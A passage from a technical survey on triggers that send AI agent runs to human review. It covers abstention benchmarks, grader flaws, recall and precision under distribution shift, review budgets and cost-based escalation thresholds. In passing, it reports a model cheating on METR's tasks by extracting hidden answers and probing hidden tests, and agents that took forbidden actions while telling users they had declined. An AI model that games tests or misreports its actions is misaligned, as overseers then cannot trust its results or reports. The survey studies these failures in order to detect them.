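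For each lasting fault, a rule defines the step at which the agent has enough evidence to identify it. With a read-only source folder, for example, the agent must have had an edit refused and either checked who owns the folder or failed to change its permissions. Across eight models and 19,371 runs, agents gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, but used up their 80 steps in 33.5%. Adding a tool for calling a person cut the share of runs that used up their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%, so results on such a test depend heavily on how the agent is allowed to ask for help.

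Chen and colleagues took the faults in ImpasseBench from documented operating-system errors, container failures and reported infrastructure problems. Most of these probably appear many times in a model's training data. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent stops when it can't proceed, which it may fail to do even when it correctly identifies the problem.

### Tasks that an agent should not finish alone

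Designers can label missing information with some confidence because they removed it themselves. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, including questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. They tested 20 models and found that reasoning training lowered the abstention rate by 24% on average. The models only answered questions, so they had no tools to discover a problem partway through.

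AgentAbstain tests tool-using agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and either decline the other or ask for clarification. The two tasks differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. In one pair, a file's metadata gives its version as 2024 while a registry lists 2025. Language models generated the tasks. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated 94% to 98% of them as well designed.

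The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they shouldn't complete. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with 28% of pairs right, and missing tools was the easiest, with 67%.

Pairs like these are useful for testing triggers. A trigger that reacts only to subject or writing style would flag both tasks in a pair or neither, so it could not separate the "safe" half of the test set from the "unsafe" half.

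Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) went further in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* to check that each task needs outside help. Annotators removed or obscured 1,131 pieces of information across 300 coding and database tasks, three to five in each. The researchers kept a task only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking for help, and if at least one model's pass rate approached 90% once the information was restored. These checks make it unlikely that the models fail simply because the tasks are too hard.

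With all the information, four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the coding tasks, given three attempts at each. When they had to decide what to ask, they solved 5% to 39% of the database tasks and 1% to 9% of the coding tasks, although the paper's text gives the best scores as 38% and 12%. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, though 55% of its questions were relevant.

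Most gaps became visible only during the work. Claude found 11% of the gaps when it had the task description but no access to the database. A trigger that reads only the customer's first message would have the same difficulty. HiL-Bench's measure of relevant questions is somewhat strict, because a language model plays the human and answers only questions about gaps on a list, so a sensible question about anything else counts as irrelevant.

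AbstentionBench, AgentAbstain and HiL-Bench all test whether a model detects a reason not to proceed. "Cancel my order" from a customer with two open orders would fit in any of them, even though the shop gets this request every week. The headphone return would not fit in these benchmarks because the customer's request is complete, the tools work, and nothing in the shop's database contradicts the 30-day policy.

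### Did the run fail?

An outcome label records how a particular agent did on a task, so it can go out of date when the agent changes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) notes that the pass rate of frontier models on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Most of the tasks labelled failures at the start of that period would be labelled successes at the end. A deployer who changes models therefore has to run the whole test set again.

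Many tasks also have more than one right answer. If a grader compares the support agent's steps with a model solution that calls the refund tool, it will reject a refund made by cancelling the order. Checking the end result avoids this problem only if the check accepts every correct solution. One task in SWE-bench Verified is to make a diagram tool read type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

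Individual steps are even harder to label, because a step may not look like a mistake until you see what happens later. In *Dream2Discern*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed an action or a tool result in recorded runs by teams of agents, then let the agents continue from there. When the original run had failed, 85.7% of the continuations succeeded. A researcher who edits a failed run to make a new test case therefore can't assume the old label still applies. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded on a second attempt even without the edit.

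ImpasseBench avoids hindsight by labelling the moment when the agent has enough evidence to stop. The label depends only on what has happened up to then, so later steps can't change it. But this method requires a known fault and a rule for recognising the evidence. Nobody could write such a rule in advance for a law that the shop hasn't heard of.

### Harder examples without new tasks

Labelled runs are expensive to collect, so Zhang and colleagues tried to train a better failure predictor without more of them. Their method, Dream2Discern, uses a language model of 4 or 8 billion parameters that reads the run so far and scores the chance of failure. Each training step finds a small change to the predictor's weights that worsens its predictions on a batch of recorded runs, then trains the predictor to do well despite that change. Zhang and colleagues call the results "hard latent variants",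 but only the predictor's internal representation of the recorded runs changes. The text and outcome labels stay the same, and the method generates no new tasks or runs.

The predictor was tested on two collections of agent runs. In AFTraj-2K, the test runs come from the same source as the training runs. In StepShield, a collection made for safety monitoring, they come from incident templates that the predictor never saw in training. The 8-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.96 on AFTraj-2K and 0.94 on StepShield. At thresholds that caught 95% of failing runs, it also flagged 32% of the good runs in AFTraj-2K and 53% in StepShield.

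Ordinary training accounts for most of this performance. Adding the hard variants to the predictor's training raised AUROC by 0.003 to 0.031 across the four combinations of model size and dataset. StepShield provides some evidence about unfamiliar incidents, but that evidence comes from how the dataset was split, not from the generated variants. Dream2Discern is a way to train a failure predictor, so it can't replace a test set of unfamiliar tasks.

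### When the grader is wrong

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that were missing from the description, and in 18.8% they checked for extra functions that weren't part of the described task.

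The 138 tasks aren't a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flaws OpenAI found affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. But the hard tasks matter most for measuring a trigger's recall, because many of the failing runs come from them. If a faulty test rejects a good patch, a trigger that correctly didn't flag the patch is counted as having missed a failure.

After OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, it audited that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, which put the number of broken tasks at 200 (27.4% of all public tasks). A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, put it at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could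 be higher, because both reviews covered only the flagged tasks.

Some of these flaws let bad patches pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers chose weak tests, which accept incomplete fixes, as the main problem. The pass rates also suggest that models often pass broken tasks. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. It may have done so through weak tests, lucky guesses or leaked solutions.

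A modest error rate in the grader can make a perfect trigger look poor. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs really fail. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 good runs and wrongly accepts 10% of the bad ones, it records 45 + 90 = 135 failures. A trigger that flags exactly the 100 failed runs would catch 90 of the 135 recorded failures, so its measured recall would be 67% and its measured precision 90%.

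These errors may also be more common on unfamiliar tasks, where an agent is more likely to find a solution that the test's author didn't expect. The trigger's measured recall would then be lower on unfamiliar tasks even if the trigger worked just as well on them as on familiar ones.

A language model that grades only the final message can miss what the agent did. In 115 AgentAbstain runs, or 2.6% of the tasks where the agent should have withheld an action, it took the action and then told the user it had declined. The benchmark also checks the record of tool calls, and this check caught 98 of the 115. The other 17 tasks asked only for information, so there was no forbidden action to find. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent withheld the action but never told the user why. AgentAbstain counts these as failures, although another grader could reasonably give partial credit.

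### How to score a run that cheats

An agent can also pass a test in a way the designer didn't intend. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to try to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

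The estimate depends on how METR scores those runs:

| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three figures is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Discarding the disputed runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

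Neither "success" nor "failure" works well as a label for testing a review trigger on runs where the agent passes by cheating. The answer passes, so high confidence might be justified, but a reviewer would still want to see how the agent got there. Evaluators should therefore label cheating separately and report the trigger's recall with and without those runs.

### How many runs are enough?

The number of failing runs limits how precisely a test can measure recall. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d around a recall of r, the usual approximation is:

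failing runs needed = 1.96² × r × (1 − r) ÷ d²

For a recall of 0.8 and a margin of 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.0025, or about 246 failing runs. If 10% of runs fail, the test needs about 2,460 runs. The shop's agent fails 15% of the time, so 1,640 runs would be enough.

But that gives only the overall recall. In the first section's example, only 60 of the shop's 1,000 runs are both unfamiliar and failing. To measure recall on those runs with the same margin of error, the shop would need about 4,100 ordinary runs. If it collected only unfamiliar tasks, of which 60% fail, it would need about 410. That is a good reason to build a special test set, but the collected tasks have to resemble the unfamiliar ones that customers will bring.

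Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones, because a trigger tends to make the same decision on every attempt at a task. If each task supplies m failing runs, and the correlation between the trigger's decisions on them is ρ, the shop needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many failing runs as it would with one per task. With five failing runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, it needs three times as many, or about 740 failing runs from 148 tasks. ImpasseBench's 19,371 runs also come from only 102 original tasks, so they are weaker evidence about new coding tasks than the same number of independent runs would be.

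### Building a defensible test set

The shop should first write down what it counts as familiar, such as the 5,000 tickets on which it tested the agent and the tools and policies in force on a given date. It should also keep the test tasks private, because published tasks may end up in the next model's training data.

Two people can then label each new ticket for familiarity before the agent attempts it, so that seeing the agent fail doesn't bias them toward calling the ticket unfamiliar. They should record separately whether the subject, the wording, the tools or the rules are new, because a trigger might catch one kind of change and miss another. Where possible, each unfamiliar ticket should have a familiar counterpart that differs in one detail. For the headphone return, the counterpart could be the same request with the same order dates from a country where the 30-day policy is still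 legal.

The person who judges the outcomes should not know which tasks were labelled familiar or unfamiliar. The judge needs a description of every acceptable result, such as "the customer has her money back, once, and the agent has told her so", and should check both the database and the messages. For the headphone return, the judge also needs to know the current law, because a judge working from the shop's policy page would mark the refusal as correct.

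To audit the grader, the shop should have experienced staff re-judge a random sample of passed and failed runs from both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI started its audits from tasks that models often failed or a filter had flagged, which finds flaws efficiently but can't show how many remain in the other tasks. If the audit finds that the grader makes more mistakes on unfamiliar tasks, the shop has to correct those labels before comparing recall between the two groups.

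The shop should choose the trigger's threshold on separate tasks, then report recall and false alarms separately for familiar and unfamiliar runs. For the confidence interval, it should resample whole tasks instead of individual runs, because attempts at the same task are similar. From a test set of 148 tasks, a program draws 148 at random, allowing repeats, keeps every run of each task it draws, and calculates recall. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. A task and its familiar twin should stay together in each draw, because their results are likely to be related too.

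## How many failures does a trigger catch, and how many reviews does it waste?

Once the shop has a set of labelled runs, it can count how many failures a trigger catches and how many reviews go to runs that needed no help. Recall (the share of failures that get flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of good runs that get flagged) describe the trigger itself, while precision (the share of flagged runs that are failures) also depends on how often the agent fails.

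### The same trigger at different failure rates

Suppose a trigger has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. The table shows what it would do in 1,000 runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Failures flagged | Good runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 31% |
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 4% |

The trigger is equally good in all three rows. But when only 1% of runs fail, good runs outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1, so a reviewer has to read about 26 runs to find each failure. The general formula is:

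precision = (recall × failure rate) ÷ (recall × failure rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − failure rate))

At the shop's failure rate of 15%, the same trigger would flag 120 failures and 170 good runs, for a precision of 41%. To reach 50% precision when 1% of runs fail, it could flag only 8 of the 990 good runs, a false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

Picking runs at random gives a precision equal to the failure rate, so a precision figure means little without that rate. A precision of 80% is 1.6 times what random picking gives if half the runs fail, while a precision of 4% is four times what it gives if one run in a hundred fails.

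### How a shift can raise precision and lower recall

When inputs shift, the failure rate usually changes. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of small models. The best of them, Qwen3.5-9B, made the wrong decision in 3% of unaltered episodes, but in 31% when information about the workflow's state was missing. If a trigger kept the same 80% recall and 20% false-alarm rate, its precision would rise from 11% to 64%.

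The trigger's rates would probably also change. In the first section's example, the shop's agent fails on 90 of 900 familiar tasks and 60 of 100 unfamiliar ones. Suppose the trigger catches 80% of failures on familiar tasks but only 40% on unfamiliar ones, with a false-alarm rate of 20% on both. On familiar tasks, it flags 72 failures and 162 good runs, so its precision is 31%. On unfamiliar tasks, it flags 24 failures and 8 good runs, so its precision is 75%.

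Reviewing the flagged unfamiliar cases would be much more worthwhile, even though the trigger misses 60% of the failures among unfamiliar cases. A team that judged the trigger by how often reviewers found a problem would think the shift had improved it.

### What a threshold of 0.7 would catch on coding tasks

Few studies of agents report recall at a threshold, but readers can sometimes calculate it. In Kaddour and colleagues' standard reviews, 72% of the estimates for failing patches were 0.7 or higher, so a trigger that fires on estimates below 0.7 would have caught 28% of the failures. In the bug-hunting reviews, that share fell to 45%, so the same trigger would have caught 55%.

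These two figures only set wide limits on the trigger's precision, which also depends on how many working patches scored below 0.7. The three models together produced 84 working patches and 216 failing ones. In the standard review, the trigger would have flagged about 60 failing patches, so its precision could be anywhere from 42%, if it also flagged every working patch, to 100%, if it flagged no working ones. For the bug-hunting review, the range is 59% to 100%.

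Since 72% of the patches failed, picking patches at random would have had a precision of 72%. The standard reviews separated good patches from bad ones only slightly better than chance, so their precision was probably not much higher. A threshold above 0.7 would catch more failures, but because the scores of good and bad patches overlap so much, it would also send most of the working patches to a person.

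### Learning when to escalate in content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a separate model to decide when a person should check a language model's content moderation decisions, such as whether a post contains hate speech. Each decision is a single answer, so the setting is simpler than an agent's run, but the study reports how many reviews its trigger requires.

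The moderating model answers with one of four numbers, which stand for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" and "the policy doesn't cover this". The predictor then uses three kinds of features:

- token probabilities, such as the gap between the two most probable answers (the top-2 margin) and the entropy of the five most probable tokens
- the model's stated confidence, as a number and as a band from "very low" to "very high"
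- whether the model chose one of the two "inconclusive" answers

A ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large weights, combines the features into an estimated probability that the decision is right. Bachar and colleagues also computed features from the model's written reasoning but left them out of the results because asking the model to reason made it more confident without improving its calibration.

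The researchers tested nine models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. One dataset had 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other had 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, labelled for violence and death, drugs and alcohol, and content for children. The test sets contained about 900 text decisions, 150 of them wrong, and about 300 video decisions, 45 of them wrong. The researchers kept these error counts constant to compare models. They chose each threshold on separate validation data to minimise an estimated cost.

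The paper doesn't report precision and recall for errors, but both can be calculated from its review counts and its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number. For GPT-4o-mini on text, F1 is 0.941 for correct decisions and averages 0.823 across correct and wrong ones, so it is 0.705 for wrong ones. With 150 errors and 148 reviews, the number of errors caught is 0.705 × (150 + 148) ÷ 2, or about 105. The table compares the predictor with the top-2 margin used alone.

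| Moderating model and data | Predictor: errors caught / reviews | Recall, precision | Margin alone: errors caught / reviews | Recall, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, text | 105 / 148 | 70%, 71% | 117 / 331 | 78%, 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, text | 111 / 227 | 74%, 49% | 117 / 315 | 78%, 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini, video | 38 / 80 | 84%, 48% | 43 / 107 | 96%, 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, video | 8 / 20 | 18%, 40% | 30 / 90 | 67%, 33% |

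On text, reviews triggered by the predictor were much more likely to catch an error than those triggered by the margin. For GPT-4o-mini, the predictor triggered fewer than half as many reviews and missed only 12 more errors. Across the seven models tested on text, its recall ranged from 62% to 82% and its precision from 49% to 71%.

On the videos, recall ranged from about 15% to 84% across nine models. Bachar and colleagues describe the drop from 90 reviews to 20 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a saving, but the predictor missed 37 of that model's 45 errors. The weaker results may be partly because the training set had only about 800 video examples, compared with 3,500 for text.

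All three kinds of feature helped. For most models, removing the token probabilities raised the estimated cost the most. Removing stated confidence raised it by roughly 5% to 15%.

However, the reported savings look too large. For GPT-4o-mini on text, the reported cost falls from $127 without review to $38 with the predictor. The paper's formula leaves caught errors out of the losses and then also subtracts the loss avoided by catching them, so it counts the same benefit twice. The paper sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 times that of an undetected error. If an undetected error costs one unit, the 150 errors cost 150 units without review. With the predictor, 45 missed errors and 148 reviews cost 45 + 0.64 × 148, or about 140 units, a saving of 7%.

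At that cost, reviews are worthwhile only if more than 64% of the flagged decisions are wrong. The predictor reached that level in 2 of its 16 combinations of model and dataset. If a review cost a tenth as much as an error, the total for GPT-4o-mini on text would fall from 150 units to about 60, so the method could still be worthwhile where reviews cost much less than errors.

Bachar and colleagues did not test the predictor on unseen languages or categories. They discuss their two datasets as evidence of generalisation, but they trained and tested the predictor on examples from the same dataset each time. The results for 12 languages therefore don't show how well it would work on other languages.

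### Catching agents that fail silently

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a trigger on whole agent runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of the τ²-bench customer-service benchmark. The test aimed to detect runs in which the agent missed the goal without crashing or reporting an error. In most of these runs, the agent gave up and ended with a polite message.

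Their detector learns only from successful runs. It records the model's internal state just before each action in a new run and measures how far that state is from the average for successful runs. The largest distance is the run's score. A combined version also considers how far the run's text is from the text of successful runs and whether any tool returned an error. The researchers set the threshold so that a chosen share of successful runs would exceed it. This is essentially an OOD detector with successful runs as its reference, but the researchers judged it by the failures it caught.

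The table shows results for the combined version with a small Llama model. The last two columns recalculate precision for lower failure rates.

| False-alarm rate | Recall | Precision in the test | Precision if 5% of runs fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 99% | 38% | 10% |
| 10% | 63% | 98% | 25% | 6% |
| 20% | 71% | 96% | 16% | 3% |

Precision in the test was nearly perfect because 144 of the 165 runs failed. Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge this and recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review, since most alerts would be false if failures were rare.

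The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because the test had only 21 successful runs. A rate of 10% means the detector flagged two of them, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 30%. If 5% of runs failed, a true rate of 30% would reduce precision from 25% to 10%.

The detector also did worse on failures in which no tool returned an error. On 73 such failures, the internal distance had an AUROC of 0.62. The headphone refusal would belong in this group, since every tool worked.

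Text distance had an AUROC of 0.81 when GPT-4o wrote the customer's messages, but only 0.55 when a local open model wrote them, while the internal distance stayed at about 0.8. A trigger based on text distance could therefore work well with simulated customers and fail with real ones.

Run length was unreliable in a different way, because it helped identify failures on airline tasks but not on retail tasks. On airline tasks, failing agents wrote longer transcripts than successful ones, and length alone had an AUROC of 0.74. On retail tasks, failing runs were slightly shorter, and the AUROC was 0.46.

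### Measured recall and false alarms

The table lists results that include recall at a specific threshold, with agents first. Several false-alarm rates are calculated from published counts. "None" in the shift column means that the test data came from the same source as the data used to develop the trigger.

| Signal | Shift | What counts as a positive | Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
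| Stated confidence, standard review (Kaddour and colleagues) | None | Failing patch | Fixed at 0.7 | 28% | Not reported |
| Stated confidence, bug-hunting review (Kaddour and colleagues) | None | Failing patch | Fixed at 0.7 | 55% | Not reported |
| Distance from successful runs (Naagarajan and Streif) | None | Failed run | From successful runs | 63% | 10% |
| Trained predictor (Dream2Discern) | None | Failed run | Chosen for 95% recall | 95% | 32% |
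| Trained predictor (Dream2Discern) | New incident templates | Failed run | Chosen for 95% recall | 95% | 53% |
| Combined features, text (Bachar and colleagues) | None | Wrong decision | From validation data | 70% | 6% |
| Combined features, video (Bachar and colleagues) | None | Wrong decision | From validation data | 84% | 16% |
| Probability and consistency, trivia (Hobelsberger and colleagues) | None | Wrong answer | Fixed at 0.8 | 83% | 24% |
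| Probability and consistency, yes-or-no questions (Hobelsberger and colleagues) | None | Wrong answer | Fixed at 0.8 | 86% | 62% |
| Internal states (Hofmann and colleagues) | From BBC articles to CNN and Daily Mail | Unfamiliar text | Passes 95% of BBC articles | 87% | 5% |

False alarm rates can vary widely even without a shift, as in the two rows for GPT-4o-mini as a moderator and the two for a small Llama model answering questions. For the Llama model, the same method and threshold flagged 24% of correct trivia answers and 62% of correct yes-or-no answers.

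Only one of the agent results, Dream2Discern's on new incident templates, involves a shift. At the shop's failure rate of 15%, a recall of 95% with a false-alarm rate of 53% would mean reviewing 593 of 1,000 runs to catch about 143 failures. The 32% false-alarm rate from the unshifted test would mean about 415 reviews. The two tests used different collections of runs, so the new incident templates may explain only part of the difference.

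Nobody seems to have published both recall and false alarms for token probabilities, stated confidence or agreement between samples when an agent's inputs shift. The closest substitute is Bakman and colleagues' average recall error, which covers only question answering and leaves out false alarms.

### Why AUROC can't fill the gap

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a team uses only one, and two scores with the same AUROC can perform very differently there.

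Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs fail. Score A gives 60 of the failures the lowest confidence, but can't distinguish the other 40 from good runs. Score B gives 540 of the 900 good runs the highest confidence, but can't distinguish the other 360 from failures. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. The table shows how many failures reviewers would find, on average, if they read the least confident runs first.

| Runs reviewed | Failures found with score A | Failures found with score B |
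|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 11 |
| 100 | 62 | 22 |
| 460 | 77 | 100 |

Score A is much better for a team that can read only a few runs, while score B is better for a team that must catch every failure and has time to read almost half the runs.

The choice of threshold also affects how many errors a trigger catches and how many reviews it requires. For GPT-4.1-mini on the moderation videos, Bachar and colleagues' predictor and the top-2 margin had similar AUROCs (0.84 and 0.85). At their chosen thresholds, the predictor caught 20 of the 45 errors in 40 reviews, and the margin caught about 36 in 85 reviews.

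Bakman and colleagues mostly used another summary, the prediction rejection ratio. It measures how much the accuracy of the remaining answers rises as the least confident ones are removed, on a scale where random removal scores 0 and perfect removal scores 1. This is closer to a review decision than AUROC, but it averages over every share of answers removed, from none to all, so it doesn't show how many failures a team would catch by reviewing the least confident 5%.

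### When reviewers can read only a few runs

Many teams have a fixed number of reviewers, so they start with a budget. If the shop can review 50 of its 1,000 runs, it can catch at most 50 of the 150 failures, a recall of 33%, even with a perfect score. With 100 reviews, the limit is 67%. In general:

highest possible recall = share of runs reviewed ÷ share of runs that fail (up to 100%)

Real scores catch fewer failures. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that the scores of good and failing runs form two bell curves of the same width. The table shows how many of the shop's 150 failures reviewers would find among the least confident runs under this assumption.

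| AUROC | Failures found in 50 reviews | Failures found in 100 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 8 (5%) | 15 (10%) |
| 0.65 | 17 (11%) | 30 (20%) |
| 0.75 | 26 (17%) | 44 (29%) |
| 0.85 | 37 (25%) | 62 (41%) |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 50 (33%) | 100 (67%) |

The bell curves fit Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector fairly well. Given its AUROC of 0.86, the curves predict a recall of about 60% at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and Naagarajan and Streif measured 63%. But the estimate can be far off when scores have a different shape, as scores A and B show.

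The 0.65 row is probably the most realistic for the shop, because Oh and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.69 for simple signals on customer-service tasks. There, reviewing the least confident 10% of runs finds twice as many failures as reviewing a random 10%, but still misses 80% of all failures.

Stated confidence is also hard to use with a small review budget, because models tend to repeat a few numbers. If 200 runs tie for the lowest score, 60%, and reviewers can read only 50, they have to choose the 50 at random or use another signal.

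*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* provides figures for a large review budget, enough to cover half of all runs. Its untrained agent succeeded in 20.1% of household tasks overall, and in 36.2% of the half in which it was most confident during the first three steps. In 1,000 runs, the confident half would contain 319 of the 799 failures. Reviewing the other half would catch the remaining 480, a recall of 60%. Precision would be 96%, compared with 80% for a random half.

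That result is close to the limit, since even a perfect score could catch only 63% of the failures by flagging half the runs. Training the agent to state its confidence more accurately did not improve the result. The success rate in the confident half was 34.9% to 36.2% afterwards. The study also reports success rates among the most confident 10% and 25% of early steps, which helps a deployer decide what to let through. It doesn't report the failure rate among the least confident 5% or 10%, which a team with few reviewers would need.

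### Budgets during a shift

When more runs start to fail, a fixed threshold can trigger more reviews if the agent's confidence falls. A fixed budget keeps the number of reviews the same, so the highest possible recall falls. If the shop's failure rate rose from 15% to 40%, 100 reviews could catch at most 25% of the failures, down from 67%.

A live agent also has to decide whether to request review as each run happens, before the day's least confident runs can be identified, so the shop needs a threshold based on past scores. If a distribution shift lowers every score, the agent may use up all 50 reviews by noon, and the afternoon's runs will go ahead unchecked.

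A flagged failure also helps only if the reviewer recognises it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a simulation in which the trigger passed suspicious steps to a separate judge. With an assumed error rate for the judge, the system made 83% of the detections it would have made by judging every step, using 8% as many judge calls. With the judge's measured error rates, the share of detections fell to 43%. The simulation generated its own signals without running a language model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

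A team can't tell how many failures the trigger misses by reviewing only flagged runs, but it could also review a few random unflagged ones. Suppose the trigger flags 50 of 1,000 runs each day, and reviewers find that 17 of those 50 failed. Over a month, the team also reviews 300 random runs from the 950 left unflagged each day and finds that 42, or 14%, failed. That suggests the trigger misses about 133 failures a day and catches 17 of about 150, a recall of 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 15%. If the inputs changed during the month, the average could hide a recent drop in recall, so the team should also compare the random reviews week by week.

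## When should an agent hand over to a person, and does it?

A deployer who knows the cost of a review and the cost of a mistake can calculate the confidence below which a run should go to a person. The calculation is simple, but it assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate and that the reviewer will catch the mistake.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a review takes $5 of the shop's staff time and a wrong decision costs $20. If the support agent has a chance p of being right and acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) × $20. If it escalates, the cost is $5. Escalating is therefore cheaper when:

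(1 − p) × error cost > review cost

which is the same as:

p < 1 − review cost ÷ error cost

Here an error costs four times as much as a review, so the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If an error cost 50 times as much, the threshold would be 0.98. If an error cost less than a review, the agent should never escalate.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost when the agent's estimates are accurate. They also show that a constant bias in the estimates shifts the threshold. An agent that overstates its chances by 0.20 reports 0.75 when its real chance is 0.55, so its effective threshold is 0.55. It would act alone on a decision with a 60% chance of being right, at an expected cost of $8, although a review would cost $5. An agent that understates its chances by 0.20 has an effective threshold of 0.95 and sends many sound decisions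 for review.

The shop could correct a constant bias by moving the threshold, but a bias that changes from task to task is harder to correct. A laptop refund also needs a higher threshold than a cable refund, because wrongly refusing it costs more.

### The thresholds that models use by default

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested which thresholds eight models use for escalating when nobody tells them the costs. In each task, the model predicted a recorded human decision: whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a user rated higher. The prompt included a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The language model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

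The hints differed in accuracy, so the researchers could measure how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to these rates and defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
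| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if the hint were always right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompt specified no costs. But neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. Replacing GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower the threshold from 91% to 53% with the same prompt. The thresholds are also approximate, because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

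The researchers then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models' real accuracy was 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and a real accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of comments, so no single change of threshold could correct both errors.

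The models escalated more often on some subjects. In a separate test on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, six models escalated 68% to 98% of cases, even with a hint.

### Teaching the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models in the prompt that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, then measured how often each model chose the option with the lower expected loss. The correct policy was to escalate when the hint's accuracy was below 75%.

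| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs alone had little or no effect on the Qwen model but improved GPT-5-mini by 11 points, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction that it has no effect on its own. Both models did best when they were told the costs and also reasoned at length before deciding.

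The researchers also fine-tuned the Qwen model on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the hint, calculating the expected cost of acting, and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The examples covered hotels, loans and comments, with errors costing between 2 and 50 times as much as a review. In tests with three wordings of the costs, the fine-tuned model made the right choice every time on loans, comments and films, although its training included no films. On hotels it scored 100% with two wordings and 98.3% with the third.

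This shows that a model can learn the cost rule and apply it to a new subject. But the hint gave the model the hardest part, the chance of being right, and left it only a short calculation. When the researchers removed the hint on the hotel and loan tasks, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the chance of being right, usually putting it between 75% and 85%.

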